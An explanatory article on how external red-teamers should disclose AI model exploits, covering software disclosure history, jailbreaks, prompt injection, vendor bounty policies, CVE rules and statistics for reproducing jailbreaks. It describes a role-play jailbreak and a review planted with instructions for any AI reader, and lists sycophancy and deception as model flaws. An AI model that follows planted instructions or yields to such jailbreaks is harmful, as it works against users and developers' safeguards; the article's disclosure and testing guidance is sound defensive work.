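# Disclosing AI model exploits: norms for external red-teamers and sanctions for publishing without reporting

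## Software vulnerability disclosure and what changes with AI models

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in a product, usually first to the company that can repair it and later to the people who use it. The practice developed around ordinary software, but the companies that train and offer AI models (developers) now receive similar reports from external red-teamers (testers), outsiders who have got a model to do something its developer meant to prevent. Most of the rules for testers come from software security, where vendors and the people who find flaws argued over them for decades.

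### Three ways to handle a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in another party's software can tell the vendor (the company or project that maintains it), the public, or both, in either order. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* places every policy between two extremes, telling everyone everything immediately and never telling anyone anything. It cites Carnegie Mellon University research that found neither extreme to be best for society.

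Private reporting with no deadline is one of the least public forms of disclosure. The finder tells the vendor, who decides when, or whether, to tell the public. The rationale is that attackers also read announcements, so nobody should announce a flaw before a fix exists. Researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, had worked this way for more than a decade before they gave it up. But many fixes took over six months, and some reports never led to a fix (Project Zero, 2019). A more recent policy, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), still leaves timelines open-ended by default for flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, though the company keeps the right to publish when it sees a public interest in doing so.

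The opposite choice is immediate full publication, which releases all the technical details, sometimes with working attack code. Its best-known venue was Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Bassill, in *Vulnerability disclosure*, gives two arguments for it: vendors will not patch unless forced to, and people who run computers cannot defend against vulnerabilities they have not heard of. The drawback is that, in the days after publication, attackers know as much as a vendor that has only just started on a repair.

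Coordinated disclosure combines the two. The finder tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed or stated period, called the embargo, during which the finding stays private. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and users eventually learn of the flaw even if the vendor would prefer they didn't. The term is used in more than one sense. TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?* traces it to Microsoft in 2010, while Project Zero has used it for the older arrangement in which the vendor alone sets the date. The broader sense, with an agreed or stated period, is the useful one for AI.

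### How coordination became the norm

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between machines, disrupted much of the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM, the Computer Emergency Response Team was formed on 14 November at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, became a go-between for people who found vulnerabilities and software vendors. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* outlines how it accepts a report, contacts the vendor, helps to develop and test a patch where necessary, warns other vendors whose products inherit the flaw, and publishes a notice.

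For its first twelve years, CERT did not publish flaws that vendors had left unpatched. Information Security News described well-known bug hunters outside CERT who gave companies a few hours' notice, and many others who preferred to work quietly with the vendor and announce the patch. CERT/CC (2000) then announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for active attacks and for especially serious or trivial threats. It continued to withhold exploit code, as Government Technology noted at the time. The 45-day rule, which still stands, gave vendors time and the public a guaranteed date, while attackers had to write their own exploits.

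Governments later endorsed the general approach. The US Department of Commerce convened talks between researchers and vendors in 2015, and the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity gave member states until 17 October 2024 to adopt a coordinated disclosure policy.

Two international standards describe how vendors should handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147, which ISO (2018) lists as current but due for revision, covers receiving reports and publishing information about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work between those steps, with requirements and recommendations for processing and remedying reported flaws (IEC, 2019). Both address vendors, so neither gives a vendor much basis for objecting when a finder publishes early. That may change slightly, as ISO has a working draft of a new 30111 that adds disclosure to the title and applies to anyone who handles vulnerabilities.

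Project Zero made the 90-day deadline familiar, partly by enforcing it against large companies. It published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed the deadline, and the controversy led Google to add a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). By July 2025, the team had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them without a patch. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, with no comparison group, and few finders have Google's backing. The team acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those with no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other reports.

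A 90-day embargo makes sense only if the flaw stays secret for 90 days, and AI tools have made that doubtful. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online store and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Google's Project Zero would respond by publishing at 90 days from 13 November 2026, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, and by shortening the period in two steps. Three days after that announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set even shorter windows. Ninety days was never universal. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* describes a programme that buys flaws from researchers, passes them to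 vendors and has long allowed more time than Google.

| Who reports the flaw | Time from report to publication |
| --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable |
| Zero Day Initiative, per TechTarget | 120 days as the general rule in 2022; 30 to 90 where an earlier patch had failed |
| Project Zero, per Silvanovich | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest |
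| OpenAI | No default deadline |

Some security professionals criticize the shorter periods. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will burn out and give up. For AI testers, the policies' limited scope matters more. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows cover flaws that those companies find in other people's products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* states that the new windows do not generally apply to what outside researchers report to Anthropic.

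### Models, prompts and jailbreaks

Suppose a bookshop puts an AI assistant on its website and forbids it to give away the ending of any detective novel.

The model is the program that writes the assistant's replies, using patterns it learned from a very large quantity of text. A prompt is the input the model responds to, such as a customer's question about which novels are set in Venice. A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system that screens prompts or answers and blocks prohibited ones. In the shop, it would read each draft reply and block any that named the murderer.

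A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A customer might ask the assistant to play a retired detective reminiscing about the case, and the "detective" might then name the culprit. Kumari, in *Explained*, attributes the weakness to a conflict between training models to follow instructions and training them to refuse some instructions, and to safety training that may not cover every way of phrasing a request. Results can also vary between attempts, so a prompt that fails once may work when the customer repeats it.

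A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of prohibited requests. In the bookshop example, it would make the retired detective reveal the ending of every book in stock and the secret shortlist for the shop's book prize. Universal jailbreaks are not especially rare. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that one of its two writers found tens to hundreds of them in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

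In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the person using it. If the bookshop's assistant summarises readers' reviews, an author could end a review with a line telling any AI that reads it to recommend his novel. A customer who asked for a summary would then get an advertisement. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user is usually the one working against the developer's rules, prompt injection can make the model act against an innocent user.

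### Who tests, and through which channel

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluation by how independent it is from the developer. It can be done in-house, under contract, or with no contractual relationship, with grey areas throughout. External red-teamers can fall anywhere in this range except in-house.

Contracted evaluators test under an agreement with the developer, often before release. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, does this for many of the large developers. Bounty participants accept a programme's terms for the chance of a reward. Academics test in order to publish, usually with no contract beyond the terms of service that every user accepts, and Longpre and Appel warn that broad readings of those terms can deter the research. Independent hobbyists work under the same terms of service, out of curiosity or for the reputation,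 and may have no professional contact at the developer. The same finding can therefore reach the public from testers with different obligations to the developer.

Companies receive vulnerability reports through disclosure programmes and bug bounties. A disclosure programme gives researchers a way to submit reports and a policy on how the company will handle them. A bug bounty also pays for qualifying reports, under published or signed terms. Accepting payment does not always prevent researchers from publishing. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a bounty for flaws in Google's products that has always allowed coordinated publication. The programme will also publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 if they earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix.

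AI bounties, by contrast, have tended to restrict what testers can reveal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only from testers who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. Anthropic also runs an unpaid channel for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5, which requires no NDA and lets testers publish once they have coordinated the timing. Both writers are testers campaigning for looser terms, though their description of both kinds of programme does not depend on that.

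### Three kinds of unauthorised publication

Disputes over AI exploits tend to run together three different acts, all of which put a finding in public against the developer's wishes.

When a tester publishes a jailbreak without ever reporting it, the developer learns of it at the same time as everyone else. The main objection to this is that it is unsafe. Project Zero defends its own releases of unfixed software flaws by arguing that each flaw is usually only one step in an attack, so an attacker still has substantial work to do. A jailbreak may require no further work, since anyone who can read the prompt can paste it in. Whether the tester has broken a promise is a separate question, because a hobbyist may have agreed to nothing beyond the terms of service. A report still counts if the developer doesn't answer it. Barton-Cooper sent details of a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI,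 the developer of Grok, gives for model issues, and received only an automated reply. If he had then published the jailbreak, it would have been false to say that he never reported it.

A tester who reports a flaw, accepts an embargo and then publishes before it ends can be faulted for the timing, but not for failing to report. But early publication does not prove that the tester was the source. The Decoder describes a Linux case in which the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute the system. Within hours, other people who had found the same class of flaw independently, and had not agreed to any embargo, published it.

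Publishing information covered by an NDA may be neither premature nor dangerous. Anthropic's bounty terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. A participant could report a jailbreak at once, wait for the fix, describe the finding in general terms a year later and still be in breach. A participant who finds a jailbreak covered by the NDA and posts it instead of submitting it has both failed to report and broken a contract.

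### What coordinated disclosure takes for granted

The software procedure assumes that one owner can act on a report, that the report describes one defect, that one fix removes it, and that the fix is finished on a definite date. AI models strain all four assumptions at once. Ordinary software does not always meet them either. BSI's *Cybersecurity multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* exists because vendors share components, so one flaw can have several owners.

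Longpre and Appel observe that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar systems from other companies, and that other firms build the models into products, often without the public knowing. A tester who reports a flaw to only one developer therefore leaves most of the affected parties uninformed.

A code defect is an identifiable error that a specific change removes. Many AI findings are instead behavioural flaws, which are unwanted tendencies in what a model says or does that can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports on a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears.

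Opinions differ on how many jailbreaks a single fix can prevent. Google has defended excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme on the grounds that they need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They may be right that this works for a known class, but it gives no assurance that the model will resist new techniques.

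An embargo that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" would have no obvious end date for an AI model. Even for code, Silvanovich writes, deciding whether a vendor had fixed a bug was always difficult and often took several rounds of messages, and Project Zero has now stopped making its deadlines depend on that decision. With a model, a fix may only reduce how often an exploit works. Kumari cites an Anthropic test in which safeguard classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, which still lets through roughly 440 prompts.

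## Deciding whether a finding is a security vulnerability or a behavioural flaw

A tester who finds a flaw in a model must first decide what kind it is, because under some policies the category determines whether the developer gets any warning before publication. If the tester has signed a bounty agreement or an NDA, the contract may require a report whatever the category. Other testers must decide whether the finding is enough like an ordinary security hole for the customs of software disclosure to apply.

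The usual definition of a vulnerability concerns the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, so it leaves out many of the ways models go wrong. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that many serious reports of bias may not fit this definition. It proposes the word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope that the designers defined. The term can cover biased output, but it doesn't tell a tester which flaws to report before publishing.

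### Transluce's two categories

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit AI evaluator dated 27 August 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that meets all of these conditions:

- It has a clear definition, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, with a meaningful capability gain (help beyond the tools they already have).
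- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Conventional cybersecurity flaws generally qualify as security vulnerabilities. Transluce says a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses also qualify, such as those that expose biological or offensive cyber capabilities, and universal jailbreaks that someone could use for the same purposes. Transluce will generally tell the developer about these before the public, and will normally publish within 60 days. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

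Most of Transluce's findings are behavioural flaws rather than security vulnerabilities. Its examples include sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users or agree with them), manipulation, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors, so the label does not indicate how serious a flaw is.

Transluce has no default for behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to give the developer notice. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether the developer is likely to fix it during the notice period. It also considers whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public. Publicity may let consumers choose a safer product without helping attackers.

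Transluce wrote this policy to fit AEF-1, a standard that requires independent evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Other evaluators who adopt the standard may distinguish security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws differently.

### What makes a flaw behavioural

Suppose the bookshop's website has a code defect that lets a customer see a stranger's order by changing the order number in the page address. A programmer can find where the code should have checked who was asking, add the check, and confirm that such requests now fail.

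Now suppose the shop's AI assistant tells everyone who uploads a manuscript that it is ready for a publisher. This tendency comes from the assistant's weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, so no single line of code is responsible. The same weights also produce the assistant's useful replies.

There is also no agreed specification to check the assistant against. Everybody accepts that customers should see only their own orders, but the developer, the shop and the novelist may disagree about how much encouragement a weak novel deserves. This is a problem for the definition in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, because a behaviour can fall outside the intended scope only if somebody has written that scope down.

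Behaviour also varies with the run and the context. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review from late 2024, reports that closely related models could respond differently to the same question, and that further training could make a problem disappear and later return. When Google's staff could not reproduce a failure, they did not know whether they or the tester had made a mistake, or whether the failure happened about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, if the attempts are independent, someone who tries a prompt 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it fail.

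Retraining or a new filter usually just lowers the failure rate. If retraining cuts an assistant's undeserved praise for novels from one manuscript in five to one in two hundred, the assistant is much better, but a tester can still truthfully report that it overpraises bad novels. Somebody therefore has to choose the failure rate at which the flaw counts as fixed.

An undesirable response is not always a behavioural flaw in this sense. The shop may have given its assistant written instructions to praise all manuscripts, and deleting a sentence could solve the problem. A tester should therefore check, where possible, whether the cause lies in the model or in the software and instructions around it.

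### Four findings on either side of the line

An assistant that shows one customer another customer's private data is the easiest case to classify. Nobody defends the behaviour, a thief could exploit it immediately, and the company can restrict what the assistant is able to retrieve. GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes a similar flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The entry lists the exact software versions that fixed this leak, although models in general remain susceptible to planted instructions.

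The classification is less obvious if the model memorised the private data during training and recites it. The person whose address is revealed is harmed just as much, but the developer cannot fix the leak by adding an access check and may have to retrain the model or filter its answers. Two leaks that look identical to the tester can therefore fall into different categories.

A universal jailbreak that yields real help with a biological weapon clearly meets the conditions on undesirability and harm. It is less clear that it meets the feasible-fix condition, because a developer can train a safeguard classifier to recognise the technique, but a variation may still get through. Transluce lists such jailbreaks as examples of security vulnerabilities, so the developer will generally get notice. Under a policy without named examples, the tester would have to decide whether blocking one technique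 counts as a fix.

Sycophancy towards distressed users is harmful but of little use to an attacker. If a model agrees with a user who is convinced that his family is plotting against him, he is at risk whether or not anyone publishes the finding, and keeping it private would leave other families unaware. The developer may also dispute where sympathy ends and sycophancy begins. Transluce would treat this as a behavioural flaw, and its factors mostly favour prompt publication. Notifying the developer first might still be worthwhile if a recent update introduced the behaviour, since the developer could withdraw the update within days.

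A jailbreak of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is hard to classify. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or force anyone to update them, so the jailbreak fails the feasible-fix condition for those copies even if it produces dangerous information. On a strict reading it is therefore a behavioural flaw, although the same technique used on a model that runs only on the developer's servers could be a security vulnerability.

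Publishing the open-weight jailbreak would also do more lasting damage, since attackers could use it indefinitely. Transluce makes an exception for such information hazards. It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially where nobody can feasibly patch the system, and it may give the developer more detail than the public. The tester may therefore have no default duty to warn the developer but still have a strong reason not to publish the method.

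### When no fix is feasible

The open-weight model is an extreme example of a general problem with Transluce's definition. Under that definition, the harder a flaw is to fix, the weaker the developer's claim to advance notice. The developer would by default be warned about a missing access check that a programmer could repair in an afternoon, but may get no warning about a dangerous tendency that nobody knows how to remove.

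There is a reasonable case for publishing some findings without an embargo. Notice gives a developer time to make a repair, and if no repair is coming, an embargo only keeps users ignorant. Much of the useful criticism of AI models concerns problems that nobody has solved. If every such problem required an embargo, developers could keep a lot of that criticism from the public while they looked for an answer.

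But even a developer that cannot fix a flaw can use a warning to watch for attempts to exploit it, switch off a feature, or alert companies that have built products on the model. An outside tester is also badly placed to judge whether a fix is feasible, as she may know little about the developer's training methods or its other safeguards. The obvious way to find out is to ask the developer, which already gives it notice. Feasibility may also change, since a flaw that once required retraining to fix may later need only a few new examples for a classifier.

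It would make more sense for testers to decide whether to warn the developer based on how dangerous the finding is, and how long to wait before publishing based mainly on the prospects for a fix. They would then notify the developer of a jailbreak with serious potential for misuse even if no fix existed, but could publish a report on sycophancy promptly. Transluce's policy allows this approach but doesn't require it outside the policy's named examples.

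### Which findings vendors accept

Companies make a similar decision when they choose which reports to accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 companies drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They collected 168 disclosure policies from bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites, and classified what the policies said about AI. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (kappa = 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement).

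Of the companies studied, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. The study also sorted the companies by posture.

| Posture towards AI flaws | Companies | Who they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proactive | 46 | 9 encourage AI reports and support testers; 29 add AI to their existing rules; 8 send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel |
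| Silent | 115 | 66 run their own policies, which omit AI; 49 use an outside platform that has a field for AI reports |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel; 7 refuse AI reports |

The counts don't quite match. The 46 proactive companies and the 7 that refuse AI reports add up to 53 with an explicit position on AI, but the 18% figure is based on 48. The difference is too small to affect the general picture.

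Whether a policy accepted a report depended heavily on the type of flaw. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, whereas three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Only one accepted hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and six excluded them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a company's policy will usually accept a tester's report of leaked customer data but not of a jailbreak.

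Piao and colleagues found only two cases in which a company said it excluded a flaw because it was impossible to patch. One came from OpenAI, which argued that model security issues are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. Companies cited a lack of demonstrated impact eight times and claimed that the model was behaving as expected seven times. Poor reproducibility and low risk accounted for most of the other reasons. Whether a flaw can feasibly be fixed matters more in Transluce's policy than in the reasons vendors usually give.

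One explanation is that vendors regard AI security as ordinary security and much of the rest as other people's misuse of a working product. Piao and colleagues compare this to a spell-checker, which also corrects the spelling in abusive letters, though nobody could report that as a bug. But they doubt that most of the silent companies have thought this through, and suspect that many haven't considered updating their policies.

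The study covers companies' written policies as of August 2025, which can differ from what the companies do. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet it had patched a prompt-injection flaw that let an attacker run code. When a policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities, a tester can't tell from it whether the company will accept a report.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

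Google's 2024 review defends excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties more fully than most companies do. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who enters it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Jailbreaks are also hard to tell apart, which is a problem for a bounty that pays only the first person to report each flaw. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of them, and fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

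The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is persuasive when the output is a rude poem, but not when it is help with a biological weapon, which endangers people who don't use the model. Duplicate reports are a real problem for anyone running a bounty, but they only justify caution about payment. A company could accept the reports without paying for any of them.

The infinite supply of jailbreaks matters less if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them. A disclosure programme could then also judge duplicates by class, paying one reward for all the reports that the same filter would stop. The programme only needs the developer to be able to act on the jailbreak in the report, even if Google is right that no developer will ever block every jailbreak. Software companies already repair individual bugs without expecting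 to find all of them.

Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have real effects, said it was reassessing their exclusion, and planned grants for researchers to study how to classify them and recognise duplicates. It had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led to a change, much the same rate as in its wider bounty programme. That is mildly encouraging for AI reports in general, though jailbreaks were outside the programme's scope. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among the developers that exclude jailbreaks.

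### Whether a model's behaviour can have a CVE number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities, many of them vendors, assign the numbers for products within their scope. The current rules are the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August.

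The definition in those rules covers exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak violates a developer's policy, but it is debatable whether a rule against helping people make pathogens is a *security* policy. The part of the rules on identifying vulnerabilities has no provision specifically for model behaviour.

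Some of the rules favour the tester. An authority may not refuse to assign a number solely because the technology is AI, and if it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign one. It should also assign a number whether or not a fix exists, so the feasibility condition, which is so important to Transluce, is not as important here.

Under another rule, authorities should not normally treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. Safeguard classifiers are imperfect detectors almost by definition, so an ordinary jailbreak that gets past one would probably not qualify, even if the answer it obtained was dangerous.

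OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products, and its assignment policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally won't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers. A leak of another user's data from a service that OpenAI hosts could therefore be a clear security vulnerability without having a CVE number, and a tester should still report it.

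NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this general approach. It argues that a model which memorises data or yields to a hostile prompt is still doing what its training produced, and that a CVE would merely restate a weakness common to all such models. The CVE should instead go to the application that gave the model too much access or failed to check its output, it says. NVIDIA is a vendor with an interest in where the blame falls, but the GitLab flaw is consistent with this, since the entry for CVE-2024-3303 names GitLab as the affected product. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because people can identify the specific file of altered weights and stop using it.

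The CVE programme has leaned the same way. CVE Board minutes from 2025 record that its AI working group had drafted a guide to when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, and that the group believed most of the issues arose in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have since received temporary authority to number flaws that their models find in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. That authority does not cover jailbreaks of the models.

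A developer's refusal to assign a CVE number is not always final. If the finding is still private and the developer decides it isn't a vulnerability, a tester who wants a number has to open a dispute. If the finding is public and the developer refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body, which the CVE Program calls a Root, must make its own determination. The programme doesn't require any particular disclosure policy, but this procedure makes it easier for testers to get an outside ruling if they have already published.

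## Recording an exploit so that others can reproduce it

The developer needs evidence to check a finding, whatever its category. If the developer and the tester later disagree, an arbiter such as a bounty platform will need the same evidence. The tester should collect it during the test, because it often can't be reconstructed later. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran their own jailbreak experiments for *Comparison requires valid measurement* because logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

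### What the record should contain

Suppose a customer tries the retired-detective jailbreak on the bookshop's assistant. A good record of the test would look something like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Model name and version, as far as the site shows them; the shop's website chat |
| Date, time and place | 3 October 2026, 14:10 to 15:25 UTC, from Ireland |
| Account and sessions | Ordinary customer account; an identifier for each chat |
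| Settings | Chosen by the shop and not visible |
| System prompt | Not visible |
| Conversations | Full text of every chat, including the failures |
| Attempts and successes | 20 new chats, of which 13 named the murderer |
| Comparison | 20 new chats that asked for the name directly, with no successes |
| Judging | Two people who had read the novels; a wrong name counted as a failure |
| Already public? | No |

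The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. A tester who uses the model through its API (the interface for programmers) can usually choose both, and should copy them into the record. The bookshop's customer can't see either, and should note this in her record so that the developer knows what to look up.

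To show that a jailbreak made a difference, a tester has to compare it with the plain request, tried the same number of times. Testers often leave this out. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large study that tried each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times per request but tried the plain request only once. They gave the study's plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in it, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests, while the best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

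It also helps to name the rule that the answer broke. The same study included ten requests that supposedly violated OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two would clearly comply with it, and the other seven were borderline. A developer could reproduce a finding like that and still reject it because the answer didn't clearly break the policy.

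### FLARE-AI

Testers who want a ready-made structure can use FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. The project began with a survey of 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). Their forms ranged from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53 in the form used by MITRE ATLAS, which collects cases of attacks on AI systems.

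Developers told the team that they needed to know the model, its version, how it was accessed and the location, which can determine the applicable law. Claude, for instance, can be accessed through a website, an API or other companies' products. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finding was already public, although recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

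Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testers wanted a short form and warned that a long one would discourage reports, while recipients of the reports wanted detail. FLARE-AI is a compromise, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Earlier answers determine which of the remaining fields appear.

The required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Contact details are optional. A tester can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, session identifiers, statistical results, supporting files and any plans for publication. The tester can then download the report or send it to several recipients at once, including CERT/CC.

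Security researchers tried early prototypes of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained of ambiguous terms, questions with no "unknown" option and nowhere to explain an uploaded file, and Longpre and colleagues changed the form accordingly. The team has tested whether people can use the form, but has not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or helps developers act on them faster.

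FLARE-AI doesn't require a report to state how often the exploit worked. That is reasonable for a member of the public who has seen one alarming answer, but a tester who expects a reward or a dispute should treat the statistical field as compulsory. Longpre and colleagues list no field for the temperature or the method of judging success, so both belong in the steps to reproduce.

### Why an honest report can fail to reproduce

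A developer who follows the tester's steps may get a refusal even if the report is accurate, because chance affects a model's choice of words.

The model may also have changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated grading, excluded proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Users of a hosted service may never see a version number. If the developer has repaired the flaw since the report arrived, testing only the current version would make a correct report look false. Where possible, the developer should test the version that was running on the date in the report.

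An attempt to reproduce an exploit can also fail because of different filters, since a developer can vary its safeguards between models, products and accounts. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models, only three of which had Anthropic's latest type of safeguard classifier. A prompt that worked on one of the other two might fail on one of these three because of the classifier alone. Staff who test through an internal account may also meet different filters from a customer, or none. The shop's hidden system prompt can have a similar effect if the developer tests the model without it.

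Testers sometimes can't repeat their own tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful material to commercial models for grading frequently got the researchers' accounts suspended. A tester should therefore save each conversation as it happens.

The developer's logs may record which model version answered, what the system prompt was and whether a filter intervened. A session identifier lets staff find the original conversation instead of recreating it. Developers who advised on FLARE-AI wanted an even easier method, such as an automatically generated link. But only the developer can read these logs, so an arbiter should ask for the log entries rather than rely on a description from one party to the dispute.

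### How many attempts are enough

According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as using a browser) if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI periodically runs private programmes for some of them.

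If the same threshold applied to the bookshop's assistant, 13 successes in 20 attempts would be weak evidence that the exploit exceeded it, because an exploit that worked 50% of the time would do at least that well in about 13% of such tests. Ten attempts provide even less evidence. At a true rate of 50%, the chance of 8 or more successes in 10 is about 5.5%, and of 9 or more about 1.1%.

The next table gives the smallest number of successes that would be surprising at a true rate of 50%, where "surprising" means a probability below the conventional 5%.

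| Attempts | Successes needed | Chance of at least that many at a true rate of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 59 | 4.4% |

A bounty programme shouldn't necessarily demand this much, because an exploit that works exactly half the time meets OpenAI's threshold but would rarely pass such a test. Requiring 5 successes in 10 attempts would wrongly reject an exploit with a true success rate of 50% about 38% of the time, and wrongly accept one with a true rate of 40% about 37% of the time. Help Net Security's article doesn't give the number of attempts. Without it, a tester can't know how likely a borderline exploit is to pass.

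Failures need the same care, because a developer who sees no successes in 20 attempts can only put an upper limit on the exploit's success rate. An exploit that works 10% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of failing all 20 attempts. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 14%, because an exploit with that success rate would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in twenty. The same limit applies to the customer's 20 direct requests for the murderer's name.

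However, bad luck would be a poor explanation if the customer succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the developer in none of 20. Even if the exploit's true success rate were only 40%, all 20 attempts would fail in only about one of every 27,000 sets of 20. The developer should look for a difference in the model, the filters or the prompt.

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. The tester should open a new chat for each attempt, decide on the number of attempts in advance and report them all. Someone who ran 20 batches of ten attempts on an exploit that works half the time would have a 19% chance of getting at least one batch with 9 or more successes. Reporting only that batch would make the exploit look much more reliable than it is.

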